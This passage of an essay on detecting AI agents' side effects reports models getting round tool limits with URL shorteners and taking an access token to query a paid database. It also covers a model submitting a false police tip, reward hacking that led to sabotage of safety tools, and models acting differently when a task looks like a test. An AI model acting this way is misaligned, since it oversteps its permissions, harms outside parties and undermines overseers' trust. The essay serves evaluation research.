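An evaluator could answer many questions without a follow-on agent. For example, a program that reads the ledger can add up the travel entries in both versions. DELEGATE-52 already has programs that read documents from 52 fields, and researchers could extend them to answer such questions. Updates and audits still need a model or a person, because part of the difficulty is understanding how the file works.

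Later requests can also build on one another. *LEDGER* (2026), a paper on editing long documents, includes 75 such test cases of two kinds. In one example, the agent adds a definition to section 2, adds an example that uses it to section 3, and then refers to both in section 5. An evaluator could have the tested agent do the first step and a fixed follow-on agent do the other two steps twice, starting once from the tested agent's version and once from an editor's.

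Follow-on tasks must not be too hard, and accounting tasks often are. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 tasks written by experts, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average. But no model fully passed more than 21.5 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6 per cent in all eight. Partial credit, such as the share of criteria met, would therefore reveal more than pass-or-fail grading.

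The other problem is that serious damage is rare in a single edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large drop in 6.5 per cent of first round trips, so an evaluator would need 45 first round trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one large drop. It would therefore be better to have the agent edit several hundred documents and to make a few different requests of each.

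## Which side effects do follow-on tasks miss?

Running more requests on more documents makes rare damage easier to find, but only if some request involves the damaged content. Agents can also cause harm that no request in their own workspace would reveal.

### The backup that nobody needed yet

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) cites several real incidents, including Alexey Grigorev's March 2026 account, "How I dropped our production database". Follow-on tasks would reveal a dropped production database at once, because almost every later request needs the data.

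An agent told to free disk space might delete last month's backup but leave the live database alone. Reports still run and new features still work, so follow-on tasks miss the loss unless one of them needs the old data. If one request in a thousand is a restore, an evaluator has to draw about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Tasks taken from a project's history may include no restores, because restoring a backup doesn't change the code.

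Even if the evaluator samples a task that requires restoring a backup, the follow-on score is an average, so failing that task lowers it only as much as failing to correct a spelling mistake. The evaluator can give important tasks more weight, as Krakovna suggested for the future-task reward. But an evaluator who already knows that backups matter can check whether the backup is still there.

### A false tip to the police

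Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. In one test, researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they banned actions such as logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

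One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

This happened on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and that the model seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

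Suppose an evaluator saved the agent's workspace after this run and started follow-on tasks there. The tip added a record to a police website but changed nothing those tasks would use, so each task would be as likely to succeed as if the agent had stopped before submitting the form. The expected follow-on score would be zero, however many tasks the evaluator ran.

To detect any side effect, the evaluator would have had to run the follow-on tasks at the police department, and even there every task would still have been possible. A detective who received the tip would have wasted time on it, which might show up as extra effort but not as a failure.

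Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts of what its models did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

In another case, a follow-on score might have counted the misbehaviour as an improvement. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token (a digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database "without paying the fee". If the model saved the results, an agent given the next statistics task would be more likely to succeed, because it would start with data that an honest agent would not have had.

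Comparing the agency's database before and after would probably reveal nothing either, because a query like this only reads the data. Many leaks also leave the data unchanged. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the list stays intact and everyone who needs it can still use it.

### Damage that the next agent cleans up

An agent working on a program might uninstall a software package that another part of the program needs. The follow-on agent gets an error message, reinstalls the package and completes its task. It succeeds whether or not the package was removed, so the score shows no damage, although a less experienced person might have spent an afternoon fixing the problem.

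Workarounds can hide damage. If the follow-on agent finds a broken function and writes a working copy, its task succeeds. But the project now contains both versions, and the next developer may call the broken one.

Extra effort is the main clue that a follow-on agent has made hidden repairs. Pan and colleagues compared effort on the 325 tasks that their systems solved both when starting from the developers' history and when starting from the agent's own. With the agent's own history, the typical run used only about 3 per cent more tokens and made the same number of requests to the model, though one system, OpenHands, used 19 per cent more tokens. Overall, these successful runs show little sign of extensive repair work, which fits the finding that the agents almost never fixed inherited test failures. A stronger follow-on agent might repair more, and a repair that takes a single command would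 be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

### Harm that leaves every task possible

If a test keeps failing because a page asks for a password, an agent might switch off the password check. Nobody loses an option, and some later tasks become easier because the page now opens for everyone. A follow-on agent would notice only if its task involved security.

Adding more tasks of the usual kind doesn't solve this problem, because the method only counts harm that limits later tasks. That works well for vases and files, but an insulting sentence in a letter or a leaked medical diagnosis is harmful mostly for other reasons. The Damage gridworld had a similar difficulty, since bumping into the pacing person barely affected the typical random goal.

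Follow-on tasks also tend to come from the people who own the files, so anyone else's interests have no effect on the score. In some of Anthropic's cases, models used URL-shortening services to get around limits on their page-fetching tool. Rijo reports that the operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic. Follow-on tasks drawn from Anthropic's own work would never include running da.gd.

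The formula from *Be Considerate* can account for other people, but a designer has to name them and estimate what they want. That is feasible for a colleague who shares a storeroom key, but much harder when an agent can contact anyone on the internet, such as a murder victim's family.

### Regression tests are follow-on tasks fixed in advance

Evaluators can also check for damage without running another agent. The most common method in software is the regression test, which checks that existing behaviour still works, as the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench do.

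A regression test is a follow-on task fixed in advance. The task might be to read a certain file and report the three changes it lists, and a short program takes the place of the follow-on agent. If the evaluator keeps only tests that pass from the reference state, success from there is always 1, and the follow-on score becomes

score = average of [success from the agent's state − 1] = −(share of tests that fail from the agent's state).

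The score can therefore never be positive, so regression tests detect losses but not gains. They also detect the missing package before a follow-on agent can reinstall it, if some test uses the part of the program that needs the package.

Regression tests check only existing behavior, so they can't detect code that works but is awkward to extend.

### Comparing records before and after

*Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents that operate business software by writing code. It runs each task in an isolated environment, then compares the database before and after the run to list every record the agent inserted, deleted or updated. The task's author specifies the expected changes in advance by type, table, contents and number. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the task scores zero however much of the request the agent completed.

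For example, an agent might be asked to post one message about a meeting in the sales channel. The expected change is one new record in the messages table, with "meeting" in its text. If the agent also renames the channel, it fails because that change was not expected. A follow-on agent would probably find the renamed channel and still complete its task, so the follow-on task would not reveal the change.

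This comparison would catch a deleted backup if the backup is among the records it covers, and an unwanted message if the isolated environment includes the messaging service. It would miss the unpaid query, because the query changes no record.

The method is a strict kind of state distance and has the same weakness. In the kitchen, state distance couldn't distinguish a crate that somebody could push back from one stuck in the corner. *Agent-Diff* likewise gives a score of zero whether the agent adds an unnecessary label or deletes a customer account. A follow-on task could distinguish them, because the label probably wouldn't prevent any later task.

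Comparing documents is harder, because a good edit may change most of the text, which is why Laban and colleagues used round trips.

### Lists of what is forbidden or allowed

A third direct check compares the agent's actions with rules written beforehand. The instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 included a short list of forbidden actions, and submitting a form was not on it. Weld and Etzioni's hand-written rules could also miss side effects that nobody had listed.

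*Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this with its lists of authorised changes. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs across 11 models. The paper argues that evaluators must check whether the user authorised every step that changed something, as well as checking the final state. For example, an agent could email the wrong customer and then delete the message from its own records. The final state might look correct, but the customer would still have the email.

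A list of this kind would have flagged the false tip, but someone would have had to write it for randomly selected web pages that no one had looked at beforehand. The list is much easier to write for a narrow job, such as changing the date of one meeting.

Some checks can also stop an action before it does any harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly gain internet access. The program then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip involved none of these, so it probably would not have triggered the program. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report when it tested them. Those tests don't measure how well the tools handle kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen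 yet.

The table compares the methods on five examples. Its entries follow from how each check works, not from an experiment.

| What the agent did | Follow-on tasks | Regression tests | Comparison of the workspace before and after | Check of each action against a list of authorised changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted an old backup | Only if a task needs it | Only if a test restores it | Detected | Detected |
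| Sent a false tip to an outside website | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Removed a package that the next agent reinstalls | Missed, apart from extra effort | Detected if a test uses it | Detected | Detected |
| Switched off a password check | Usually missed | Only if a test tries a wrong password | Shows the edit but not the danger | Missed if the list allows edits to that file |
| Copied the same logic into four places | Detected if a task changes the logic | Missed | Shows the edit but not the later cost | Missed |

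Of these methods, only follow-on tasks can detect the harm from the copied logic or show that an agent's work has made later tasks easier.

### If developers trained agents on the score

The experiments described so far used follow-on tasks to evaluate agents, not to train them. Predictions about what would happen if a developer used the score as a reward therefore rest mostly on reasoning, although there is some evidence from similar cases.

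An agent could raise its score by preparing for tasks it expects. Suppose 30 per cent of the later tasks ask for one of ten popular features, and follow-on agents solve 60 per cent of those tasks from the reference state. If an agent builds all ten features while fixing an unrelated bug, success on those tasks might rise to 100 per cent, which adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 points to the score. The agent could lower success on all the other tasks by 8 points, which subtracts 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points, and still score 6.4. The ten features are side effects because nobody asked for them, and the developers would have to review and maintain them.

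Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this strategy could work. Agents did better on the next task when an earlier edit had already touched the functions that task needed. The experiment didn't reward this overlap. Rewarding it would give an agent a reason to make such edits whether or not they served the request, and to add unneeded code, such as settings and extension points for features that may never be built.

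Follow-on tasks can also count a requested change as a side effect. If a user asks an agent to remove an outdated part of a program, later tasks that rely on that part will fail. An agent trained to avoid such failures might leave the part in place, or do as little as the request allows. Laban and colleagues warn about training on round trips for the same reason.

If the same model does both the first task and the follow-on tasks, it could also leave notes for its successor. Good notes are ordinary documentation, which developers want, but the model might instead write down guesses about the hidden tests. It would then benefit from a helper in roughly the way Armstrong's robot did.

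Models learn to exploit their rewards in practice. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing the intended work. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. A side-effect score that agents can easily exploit might therefore lead to worse problems than repositories full of unnecessary code.

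A model may also act more carefully when its task looks like a test. The follow-on tasks start only after it has finished, so they can't reveal the test, but a small repository with a neatly worded request might. The score would then understate the damage the model does in ordinary work.

The evidence on how much such suspicions affect behaviour is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The researchers edited one transcript to add clearer signs that the exercise was reaching real systems. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real-world harm was more likely, but it attacked anyway. Because the model had been told to attack, the result is little evidence of how carefully a model tidies up after fixing a bug.

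Evaluators can reduce these risks by saving the end states of real jobs instead of staged ones and by choosing the follow-on tasks only after the agent has finished. They can also keep the score out of training and use it only for audits.

### What the checks cost

Running n follow-on tasks r times from each of two starting states takes 2 × n × r agent runs. The 270 pairs needed for a good chance of detecting an 8-point loss therefore take 540 runs. Pan and colleagues' experiment, with ten combinations of system and model, took about 6,000 runs.

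Each run of a follow-on task is a full job for an agent. In Laban and colleagues' test with tools, models made an average of 8 to 12 tool calls per edit, even though the documents were short. A regression test or a comparison of database records needs no language model, so an evaluator can run it after every job at almost no cost.

Evaluators can save money by reusing the runs from the reference state. To compare five agents on the same 270 tasks with one fixed follow-on agent, they need 270 runs from the reference state and 270 more for each agent, which is 1,620 in total instead of 2,700. But if the follow-on agent succeeds unusually often by chance in the reference runs, all five agents will look worse than they are.

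The two methods differ less in the resources they need once human labour is counted. People have to describe the expected changes for every task in *Agent-Diff* and the authorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. But follow-on tasks need preparation too. Pan and colleagues couldn't use the developers' own tests for 108 of their 300 tasks and had to write new tests, and two outside reviewers read all 300 instructions.

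Reviewing transcripts is the most direct way to find effects outside the workspace, but it is slow at scale. Anthropic had been reviewing transcripts for about three months when it published its report, and it was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk ones.

It makes sense to run the checks that take little compute on every job, and follow-on tasks only on a sample of the work that passes them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, rerunning the tests of earlier tasks would have flagged 1,349 of the 1,996 inherited states before any follow-on agent started, leaving about a third of the pairs for the comparison that takes more compute. Follow-on tasks can add the most in these cases, because the code already works and the open question is how easily somebody can build on it.
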